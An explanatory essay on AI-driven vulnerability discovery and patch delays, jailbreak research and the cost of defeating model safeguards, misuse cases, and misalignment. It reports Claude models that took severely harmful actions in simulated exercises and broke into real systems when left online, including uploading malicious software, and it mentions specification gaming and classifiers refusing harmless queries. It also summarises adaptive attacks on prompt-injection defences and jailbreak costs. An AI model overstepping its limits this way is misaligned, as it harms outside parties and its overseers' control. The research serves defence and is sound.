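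Firefox's repairs are easier to read than most because its code is public. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on compiled programs, the form in which most users receive updates. Its 100 tasks are based on real flaws in 53 open-source projects. In each task, the agent received the vulnerable and repaired programs, but no source code or description of the flaw. The relevant change could be hard to spot, since half of the updates altered more than about 1,000 lines of source code.

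To show it had found the flaw, an agent had to produce an input that made the old version fail but not the new one. To show it could exploit the flaw, it had to steal a secret from a server running the old version.

| Agent | Found the flaw | Exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

Wijayadi and colleagues also measured how much the repair itself helped. On 20 of the tasks, Codex exploited two flaws when it had only the old program and five when it also had the repaired one. A difference of three tasks could be luck, though one would expect the repair to help.

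A success rate of 20% may be good enough for an attacker, who loses some computing time on each failed attempt but can use a working exploit against many computers that lack the repair.

### How soon attackers strike

Google's threat analysts publish an average time to exploit, measured from when a repair becomes available. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives it as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) explains that the average is negative because attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a repair exists. Those attackers cannot have learned of the flaws from the repairs.

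VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reports a very different median time from a flaw's entry in the public CVE list to known exploitation. It was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025 (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

Part of the difference is between a mean and a median. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 90 days before its repair and four others 5, 10, 15 and 25 days afterwards. The mean is 7 days before the repair, but the median is 10 days after it. The two series also count days from different events and draw on different attacks. *M-Trends* uses investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes the attacks investigated as targeted, with many carried out by spies. A third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data are in content management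 systems, the software behind many ordinary websites.

Neither figure measures how often attackers learn from repairs. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, September 2026) comes closer because it separates out attacks on flaws that were already public. Markovic (2026) gives its main numbers in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Attackers exploited 141 flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The average number of zero-days exploited each month rose from 8 in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the monthly totals leaves the flaws that attackers exploited only after they were public, about three a month in 2025 and seven a month in 2026.

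Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to analyse repairs and announcements. The rise fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the number of flaws disclosed each month also doubled between January and August, which gave attackers more to choose from.

Some attacks follow disclosure closely. After an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, Google saw one group exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a faster case, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and carry out exploits against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The campaign made its first real break-in in under four hours and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. An organisation that installs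 repairs once a week would have waited three and a half days on average to install one.

### How long repairs take to arrive

Many organisations take much longer than a week to patch a flaw. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and 107 days for the rest (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they largely predate the recent surge in flaws found by AI.

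If organisations installed repairs at a constant rate with a median of 87 days, 97% of systems would still be vulnerable after four days, when the first group was exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw. The danger depends on how many systems remain unrepaired when an exploit for the same flaw appears. The medians of 80 and 87 days don't show that attackers win by a week, because they come from different sets of flaws and both sides' times vary widely.

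Attackers never seem to exploit most flaws. VulnCheck found that by July 2026 they had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Only 126 of these had entries in the CVE list, and attackers had exploited just one. Patrick Garrity, who did the research, concludes that AI currently helps defenders strengthen software more than it helps attackers find flaws first.

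This is good evidence against the fear that every AI-found flaw soon leads to an attack. The rate will probably rise somewhat, because many of the flaws were recent and exploitation often takes months. It also depends on whose count is used. Google found that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but VulnCheck lists many more exploited flaws. The 1.3% figure is also weak evidence about the patch gap, which depends on whether attackers use AI to exploit published flaws, no matter who found them or how.

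### When discovery outruns repair

AI can also lengthen the patch gap indirectly, by giving people more repairs to write and install than they can handle. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the scarce resource is shifting from finding flaws to checking them and writing and releasing repairs. Under their cost formula, if an AI system produces possible flaws for $10 each, checking each one takes $200 of a person's time, and one in five is real, then each real flaw costs $1,050 to find. Making the AI free would save only $50 of that.

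Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the resulting backlog as a queue. For a single system, the main variables are:

- *U*, the number of flaws nobody has found yet
- *η*, the number of new flaws that appear each month
- *λ*, the share of hidden flaws that people find each month without AI
- *k*, the factor by which AI speeds up discovery
- *θ*, the share of findings that need a repair
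- *μ*, the most repairs the team can make in a month
- *B*, the backlog of known flaws awaiting repair

Leaving out flaws that disappear for other reasons, such as the removal of old code, the model is

$$\frac{dU}{dt}=\eta-k\lambda U,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=\theta k\lambda U-\min(B,\mu)$$

The backlog grows without limit if findings that need a repair arrive faster in the long run than the team can deal with them. It can also grow for a long time before the rates settle to their long-run averages.

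A hypothetical system has 1,000 hidden flaws and gains 20 new ones a month. People find 2% of the hidden flaws each month, or 20, and half of these need a repair. A team that can make 20 repairs a month easily handles these ten. If an AI tool then makes discovery ten times faster, repairs are needed at a rate of about 100 a month at first, five times what the team can make. The backlog peaks at about 300 after 11 months and clears nearly four years after the tool arrives. If the team doubles its capacity when the tool arrives, the peak is about half as high and the backlog clears in a little over a year.

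The overload is temporary here because people cannot keep finding flaws faster than programmers create them. Hidden flaws fall from 1,000 to 100, and the number of repairs needed returns to ten a month. If programmers also start writing flawed code faster, perhaps with AI, the backlog may never clear.

Faghani converts a backlog into exposure by subtracting the time attackers need to build an exploit from the time defenders need to make a repair. If a repair takes 87 days and an exploit takes 30, the system is exposed for 57 days. If AI makes building exploits ten times faster, the exposure rises to 84 days. Even an instant exploit would add only three more days, while faster repair would shorten the exposure by much more.

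In this model, discovering more flaws without repairing them faster increases exposure, because the model counts only known flaws as dangerous. But a flaw that an attacker has found and defenders haven't is dangerous too, and defenders can't repair it until they discover it. The model therefore fits an organisation with a backlog of published repairs to install better than a software maker with a backlog of private reports.

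Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through networks of 260 connected systems, using invented data. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections by 60% left 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. These results are the opposite of the abstract's claim that, in such networks, limiting the connections between systems can reduce the spread more than faster repair does.

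Cosandal and colleagues use a different queue to show how a team can fall behind even if it has enough capacity on average. If *γ* flaws arrive at random each month and the team can repair *μ*, the average time from a flaw's arrival to its repair is 1/(*μ* − *γ*) months. For a team that can make 100 repairs a month, that average is about 15 hours when 50 flaws arrive each month, three days when 90 arrive and a month when 99 arrive. Teams therefore need plenty of spare capacity to repair flaws quickly.

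More attackers can also learn about a flaw before it is repaired. Suppose their number grows by 10% a day, while the share of flaws still unrepaired falls by 5% a day. Attacks across all the flaws then grow by about 4.5% a day (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045), so the few flaws with very long delays receive most of them. Cosandal and colleagues prove that the expected number of attacks per flaw is finite only if both discovery and repair outpace the growth in attackers. Otherwise it is infinite, partly because the model lets the number of attackers grow forever. They also study a version in which interest in a flaw fades.

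### Faster updates and their costs

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. A repair that becomes public at a random moment and goes into the next weekly release has a 71% chance of waiting more than two days, the longest time Epoch allowed its model. With daily releases, no repair would wait that long, but half would still wait longer than the 12 hours the fastest attack took. In practice, repairs can wait longer because they may go through a test version first. Ament and colleagues recommend shortening that stage.

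Less testing means more bad repairs. Google's figures imply that attackers have exploited about one in 431 flaws disclosed this year. If an organisation hurriedly installed repairs for 431 of these flaws, and 1% of the repairs broke something, it would suffer about four failures to protect itself against one exploited flaw. Outages like those Nadella warned about are therefore a real risk of hurrying, but hurrying can still be worthwhile, since a break-in may do far more damage than an outage. A sensible compromise would be to hurry only the repairs for flaws that attackers are most likely to exploit. The medians of 87 and 107 days suggest that organisations already do this, but only slightly.

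Automatic updates reduce the delay between release and installation. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace it for all users at once. But a faulty update can break every machine that receives it. A maker can limit the damage by sending the update to 1% of users a day before everyone else. The other 99% then remain exposed for an extra day, while any attacker in the first group can study the repair.

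### Secrecy

If publishing a repair informs attackers, makers could keep it private until users can install it, as Ament and colleagues also suggest. In open-source projects, fewer outsiders could then check the repair before release. Secrecy also protects users only until the update comes out, because attackers can then examine the compiled program, as the Windows and *CYBERBINGYM* results show.

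Even before a repair is published, leaked hints about the flaw can help attackers. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a software developer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, before the repair was public. Willison comments that discovery this fast seems incompatible with open-source projects' practice of keeping new flaws secret while they prepare repairs. One case does not show how often a rough idea is enough, but it suggests that projects cannot count on weeks of secrecy.

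AI companies can also give defenders a head start by restricting access to the models that find flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but that within five months GLM 5.3 had made comparable abilities available to anyone.

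Future head starts may be about as short. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders need the head start both to find flaws and to install repairs.

### Protections that work without the repair

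Makers can protect users during the patch gap by blocking whole classes of attack in advance. When Wijayadi and colleagues switched on standard protections that make memory errors harder to exploit, Codex could exploit only two of the 20 programs it had already broken into. These protections were in the old versions of the programs, so they would help users who had not yet installed the repair.

The same was true when Mozilla changed Firefox's design to block a common way out of its sandbox. Such changes take more work than repairing one flaw, and they can break programs that relied on the old behaviour. They also leave other routes open, as the two successful attacks on protected programs show. But a published repair helps attackers much less if they also need another flaw to get past the protections.

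### When defenders keep up

Once a repair is public, defenders keep up if nearly everyone installs it before attackers have a working exploit. The table shows the share of users who would still be exposed if people installed the repair at a constant rate:

| Half of users install within | Exploit ready after 12 hours | After 2 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 30% | 0.9% | almost none |
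| 1 day | 71% | 25% | almost none |
| 7 days | 95% | 82% | 5% |
| 87 days | 99.6% | 98% | 79% |

When exploits took a month to develop, weekly updates protected most people. If an exploit takes two days, half of users must install the repair within about seven hours to leave fewer than 1% exposed. Firefox has 200 million users, according to Epoch, so 1% is still two million people.

Moving this fast requires repair teams with enough spare capacity to handle a surge of findings, and tests good enough that people can trust updates they install at once. Speed does not protect against flaws that attackers exploit before a repair exists. Defenders have to find those flaws before attackers do, block the attacks in some other way or notice them quickly.

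These conditions may become easier to meet. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects that developers will eventually build AI into software development, which would make code harder to exploit than ever, but warns of a dangerous period before then. During that period, a browser that updates itself within hours has a reasonable chance of keeping up, while an organisation that takes 87 days depends on attackers continuing to ignore most of its open flaws.

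## AI misuse: people working against a model's safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its safeguards should have blocked. Developers fix the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit as they learn of them, much as Mozilla fixes flaws in Firefox, and some users respond by looking for new jailbreaks. Other people misuse models without a jailbreak, or run a copy of the model that its developer can't correct.

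The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* outlines several layers of safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. Many also add classifiers, which are separate models that check the user's messages or the main model's output and block anything that looks harmful. Developers may also look for malicious users and ban them.

Anthropic, for instance, trains its "constitutional classifiers" on examples generated from written rules about which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic says it can adapt quickly to new threats by updating the rules (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The output classifier reassesses the answer with each new token (a word or piece of a word), so it can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

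### Why fixed tests overstate safeguards

Researchers often test a safeguard on a list of attacks that worked on earlier models. Suppose only 1% of the attacks on the list succeed. If new attacks also have a 1% chance each, an attacker who tries 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then use it repeatedly until somebody fixes the weakness. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from their failures.

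In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. The creators of most of them had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues chose a promising method of attack for each defence and let it adapt to the results of earlier attempts. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
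|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Two of the defences that add instructions had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard test. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tests, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the people competing succeeded every time between them.

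Most of these defences are designed mainly to stop prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for another person. Only two mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and adaptive attacks beat one up to 98% of the time and the other up to 100%.

Nasr and colleagues also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence at all. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. Their results are strong evidence that fixed tests are misleading, but they don't show how difficult a jailbreak is for a real attacker.

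### The rising cost of a jailbreak

The AI Security Institute measures how many hours experts need to get past a model's safeguards. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of malicious requests to the same model. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested.

But some models had become much harder to jailbreak. The institute tested how well two leading models, released six months apart, resisted requests for help with biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the earlier model in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

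Jailbreaks for other requests are often much easier to find. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives a jailbreaking time of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models aren't reliably safer. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. According to the institute, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them, so a developer that neglects them can release a very capable model that is easy to jailbreak.

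In 2026 the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six hours here and the seven in the earlier test don't show a trend, because this test concerned cyberattacks and the earlier one concerned biology. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

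The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures the dollar cost of jailbreaking a model. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak elements. FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
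|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The difference is partly encouraging, because FAR.AI says defences already exist against every type of attack that worked. However, these prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. An expert who learned from the results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

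### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's classifiers did better in its own tests than the institute's results might suggest. In a test published in February 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a model protected by them answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten, but nobody found one.

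Willison objected that even a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would reveal a worrying gap. Such a jailbreak is less useful to somebody who needs help with every step of a project, but that person can look for a different jailbreak for each missing step. Anthropic's test therefore measured protection against the most convenient kind of jailbreak, one that works on every question, but jailbreaks that work on only some questions can also be dangerous.

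Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak for this first generation of classifiers. The classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7% and led the model to refuse about four more of every 1,000 harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needs less computation. A simple classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier that takes more computation to run. If the first check takes one unit of computation, the second takes 50, and only 2% of exchanges need the second, the average exchange takes two units to check. With this and other changes, the researchers reduced computation to a fortieth of what their baseline classifier used. The system refused about one in 2,000 queries in ordinary use. A developer can tighten a safeguard further when it uses little computation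 and rarely refuses by mistake, because the model stays useful to people who aren't attacking it.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. None found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model's. This is good evidence that such jailbreaks have become hard to find, but it doesn't rule them out. If testers found them at a constant average rate of one every 570 hours, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. At that rate, 1,000 people who each spent eight hours trying would find about 14.

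### Correcting a hosted model

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can correct it for all users at once, so there is no patch gap like the one that leaves half of organisations exposed for 87 days or more. Attackers also can't examine the old and new versions side by side as they can with Firefox, though they can still notice which requests have stopped working.

Anthropic made a correction of this kind to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic released the model on 9 June and that Amazon found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the US government banned people who weren't US citizens from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained an improved classifier, and restored access on 1 July.

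Schneier and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treats it as a quick failure of safeguards meant to prevent cyberattacks. Anthropic (2026) replied that the method allowed only routine defensive work, and that several older or weaker models could produce the same demonstration. Both may be right, since a jailbreak can get past a safeguard without giving an attacker anything new. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for jailbreak severity and invited researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

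Attackers also can't test a hosted model in private, as they can with ordinary software. In Anderson's example, Paddy can test his own copy of Windows for years without Brian noticing. An attacker using a hosted model has to send each attempt to its developer, who can keep a record and close the account. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a ban. The attacker then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. An attacker who can open new accounts freely would need about 11 of them on average to succeed, so bans work much better when new accounts are hard to get.

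Faults in AI models are also harder to correct than bugs in ordinary software. A programmer can often find the lines of code that cause a bug in Firefox and change them, but a model's weaknesses lie in behaviour it has learned. Nobody can list all the inputs that would set off a harmful answer, since with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10<sup>100</sup> different messages 20 tokens long. Training a classifier on one jailbreak may stop many similar ones, but the developer can't tell how many others still work.

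Research on image recognition gives some reason for pessimism. Since about 2014, researchers have tried to stop small changes to an image from fooling a model, such as making it label a cat as guacamole. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says that ten years and more than 9,000 papers brought very limited progress. He adds that he can tell within two days whether a defence for images works, but doubts that anyone knows how to do this for a language model. Those researchers usually assumed that the attacker had full access to the model, so a company that hides its model and watches for repeated attempts has an easier task.

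The harm from a single success also varies. If a safeguard blocks 99.9% of requests for misleading social media posts, it prevents nearly all the harm from those posts. But if people make 5,000 attempts to get help with a weapon that could kill thousands, the same safeguard lets about five through, and the chance that it stops them all is less than 1%. An answer from a model doesn't make a weapon by itself, but the developer can't rely on fixing the safeguard after the damage is done.

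### When nobody can recall the model

Developers mostly can't correct faults in an open-weight model after release, because they can't recall the copies. The AI Security Institute says people can cheaply remove the refusals trained into such a model and turn off any classifiers around it. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Faults in an open-weight model's safeguards are harder to correct than the Pentium's fault was in 1994. Intel couldn't change the chips it had sold, but their owners had a reason to want replacements. Somebody who uses an open-weight model to cause harm has no reason to replace it with a safer version. In the earlier model of faults appearing and being repaired, the repair rate *c* is close to zero for these users, whatever the developer does.

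Developers can still act before release by filtering certain dangerous material out of the training data. The model may then never learn the corresponding skills, so removing its refusals wouldn't bring them out. The institute reports early evidence that filtering can prevent harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but says it is still unclear how precise and effective filtering can be. It will probably be more useful for withholding some biological knowledge than for withholding the ability to find software vulnerabilities, since defenders need that ability to repair them.

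Strong safeguards on the most capable hosted models can also give defenders time to prepare before similar abilities become widely available. The institute calls this an "adaptation buffer". For cyber abilities it may last only four to seven months, the lag it measured for recent open-weight models. If organisations install a repair at a constant rate and half of systems have it within 87 days, about 62% would have it after four months and 82% after seven. The delay is therefore valuable, but defences that require new laws or factories could easily take longer.

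The remaining protection has to come from outside the model. Software makers can fix their programs and block whole classes of attack, and suppliers of dangerous materials can screen their buyers. These measures also protect against people who use a jailbroken hosted model or no AI at all.

### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

Most people who misuse AI may have little skill and not adapt, in which case a race against clever attackers describes misuse poorly. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) gives some support for this, reporting that malicious groups were mostly adding AI to their existing tools instead of designing new workflows around it.

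OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two influence campaigns that fit this pattern. In one, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The local people they recruited produced much of the centre's research and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

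However, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them using its models to create material for the campaign.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, but these attracted few likes, views or replies.

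Such requests seldom require a jailbreak. An impostor who wants help with an article on the conflict between the United States and Iran may send exactly the same request as a real journalist, so better refusals would do little to stop impostors without also turning away real journalists. OpenAI instead had to recognise that the accounts were part of covert campaigns and ban them. It did so without identifying the people behind the Iranian campaign.

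The objection is therefore right that much misuse isn't a contest over jailbreaks, but these operators were skilled and active. They hid their locations with VPNs, which the Russians used to get around OpenAI's ban on access from their country. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in Category 5, a level it had never before assigned to an operation it disrupted. The operators' skill was in deceiving editors, readers and their own employees.

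Account bans may not stop such people for long. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users may use different AI models for different parts of their work. AI made some of the work easier in the October campaigns, but they closely resembled those from before modern AI, so the operators could probably continue without it, and it may have added only modestly to the harm.

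OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it detects, and people who adapt well are harder to detect. So the published cases probably make misusers look less adaptive than they are. The first known Iranian article appeared 15 months before OpenAI's announcement, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout that time. The attackers who used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut were also far more ambitious than someone using a chatbot to polish reports.

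### How much of misuse is an attacker race

People without much skill can copy a jailbreak somebody else found. FAR.AI says some elements of its successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. A person who copies a jailbreak doesn't have to solve the problem again, just as a bacterium that receives a resistance gene from another doesn't have to evolve its own.

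But developers can also see a public jailbreak and repair it for all users of a hosted model. 0DIN, which sells tools for testing AI models, tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on successive Claude models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished. The test used fixed attacks, so it is weak evidence of what an expert could do, but it roughly measures how well a model resists people who can only copy jailbreaks. Against such people, developers of hosted models seem able to make progress much as they would against static faults.

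AI risk most resembles a race against attackers when skilled people want something that a well-protected model refuses to provide. They search for weaknesses, change their plans after each repair, and may need to succeed only once to cause the gravest harms. Developers of hosted models have advantages that makers of ordinary software lack, and the best safeguards have become much harder to defeat. But the evidence that safeguards can delay these attackers is stronger than the evidence that they can stop them for good.

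Influence campaigns only partly resemble a race between attackers and defenders. Their operators adapt to bans and access restrictions, but they can often use a model without trying to bypass its refusals. People who misuse an open-weight model don't need to adapt, because its developer can't correct their copies.

An attacker can also switch to a different model. If two models are equally useful for an attack, raising the cost of jailbreaking one from $58 to $14,000 gives little protection while the other can still be jailbroken for $58. A developer that stays ahead of attackers on its own model may therefore do little to reduce overall misuse unless other models capable of the same harm are also well protected.

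## AI misalignment as a fault left by training

A model can also cause harm when nobody is trying to make it. The simplest account of AI misalignment is that training leaves a fault in the model, much as Intel's engineers left entries out of the Pentium's division table. A model's parameters usually stay the same between updates, so the fault doesn't change while people look for it. The developer can find it by testing, retrain the model and go on to the next fault.

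### Whether training thinks back

The AI researcher Quintin Pope took a position close to this in an online debate over whether alignment research needs the habits of computer security. Pope argued that the laws governing training are not adversaries and do not "think back". A critic paraphrased his position as saying that no demon puts up another obstacle each time researchers get past one. Pope thought researchers should work on building an AI that doesn't game its specifications by scoring well in training in ways its designers never wanted.

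Pope thought they had already made enormous progress. He pointed to research on RoBERTa, a language model that learns from large amounts of text before researchers train it on a specific task. It tended to pick up superficial shortcuts from a small set of examples if it had first learned from little text, but to generalise from the grammar if it had learned from more.

The critic accepted that training is neutral, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the chosen data and objective. The resulting program may respond intelligently to attempts to correct it, even though the search doesn't. Whether it does depends mostly on what researchers choose to train for, so the critic wanted them to choose as cautiously as a security engineer would.

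Pope and the critic agreed that training is not an opponent, but that a misaligned AI would be one. Pope wrote that a security mindset would be appropriate once such a system existed. They probably disagreed about how easily training produces a misaligned AI, since the critic thought alignment was a narrow target that most objectives would miss.

The usefulness of testing depends heavily on how many training choices produce an aligned system. Suppose a developer's tests pass every aligned system but also wrongly pass one misaligned system in 1,000. If half of all training choices produce an aligned system, only about one in 1,000 of the systems that pass is misaligned. If only one choice in a million does, about 1,000 misaligned systems pass for every aligned one, so the tests are close to useless.

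Another participant doubted that intuitions from rocketry or security carry over to AI at all, arguing that doubling a model's size or training data usually works fine, while a rocket with fuel tanks twice as large would explode. The reply was that the comparison was about steering, and that doubling the thrust in one manoeuvre would make a rocket miss the moon. Training does seem forgiving in that it usually produces a capable model, but that is little evidence that the model has the intended aims.

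### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that worked against its correctors would have to pursue some aim fairly consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the errors of AI models are. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as picking the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes when the model attempts the same task again. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error.

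Suppose a model writes a piece of code many times, and each attempt passes a test (1) or fails it (0). If a share *p* of attempts fail, the average squared error is *p*. The average result falls short of 1 by *p*, so the squared bias is *p*<sup>2</sup>. The variance is the rest, *p*(1 − *p*), and dividing it by the error gives an incoherence of 1 − *p*. A model that always fails therefore has an incoherence of zero, while one that fails a tenth of the time has an incoherence of 90%.

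The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

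Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty alone might have explained this. The researchers therefore split the answers to each science question at the median amount of reasoning. The answers with more reasoning were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. They found a similar pattern when they split the software repair attempts by number of actions. This is the best evidence in the paper because it compares a model with itself on the same task.

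The effect of size was less clear. Larger versions of Qwen3 made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors tended to be less coherent, but that trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which means they learned which point to aim for faster than they learned to move towards it reliably.

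Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which some participants rated the intelligence of AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations, and others rated their incoherence. Those rated as more intelligent also tended to be rated as more incoherent. This is much weaker evidence, since it measures people's impressions.

### Why incoherence would make misalignment an accident problem

If these results hold for more capable systems, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than the work of an opponent. Incoherent failures are no more likely to occur in the gaps left by a repair than anywhere else. Fixing the faults that cause the most failures would then prevent most of the harm, as it did with IBM's software.

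Redundancy would work too. Suppose a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.03, so the total error falls from 0.4 to 0.13. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, its variance fell in this way and its bias stayed the same. But averaging is seldom possible when a model takes actions in the world, such as deleting a customer's records.

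Incoherent failures can also be hard to find. If a model does something harmful in one attempt out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers could still make progress against such faults, but slowly, as expected from the *K*/*t* law.

### Reasons for doubt

The paper's measure can make a fault look more random when it has only become rarer. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Counting each run as a pass or a failure gives an incoherence of 20% for the older model and 70% for the newer ones. Yet the newer models may misbehave for the same reason as the older one, only less often. This objection doesn't affect the paper's comparison of long and short answers, because their accuracy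 was similar.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments used tasks with clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for these tasks matched what people wanted reasonably well. Where an objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong objective more accurately. The paper therefore gives some reason to doubt that models will stray far from what they are trained to do, but little reassurance about the risk of training them to do the wrong thing.

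The models in the study are also well behind those of late 2026, and some later failures look more consistent. In July and September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs because the company's name matched the fictional target's.

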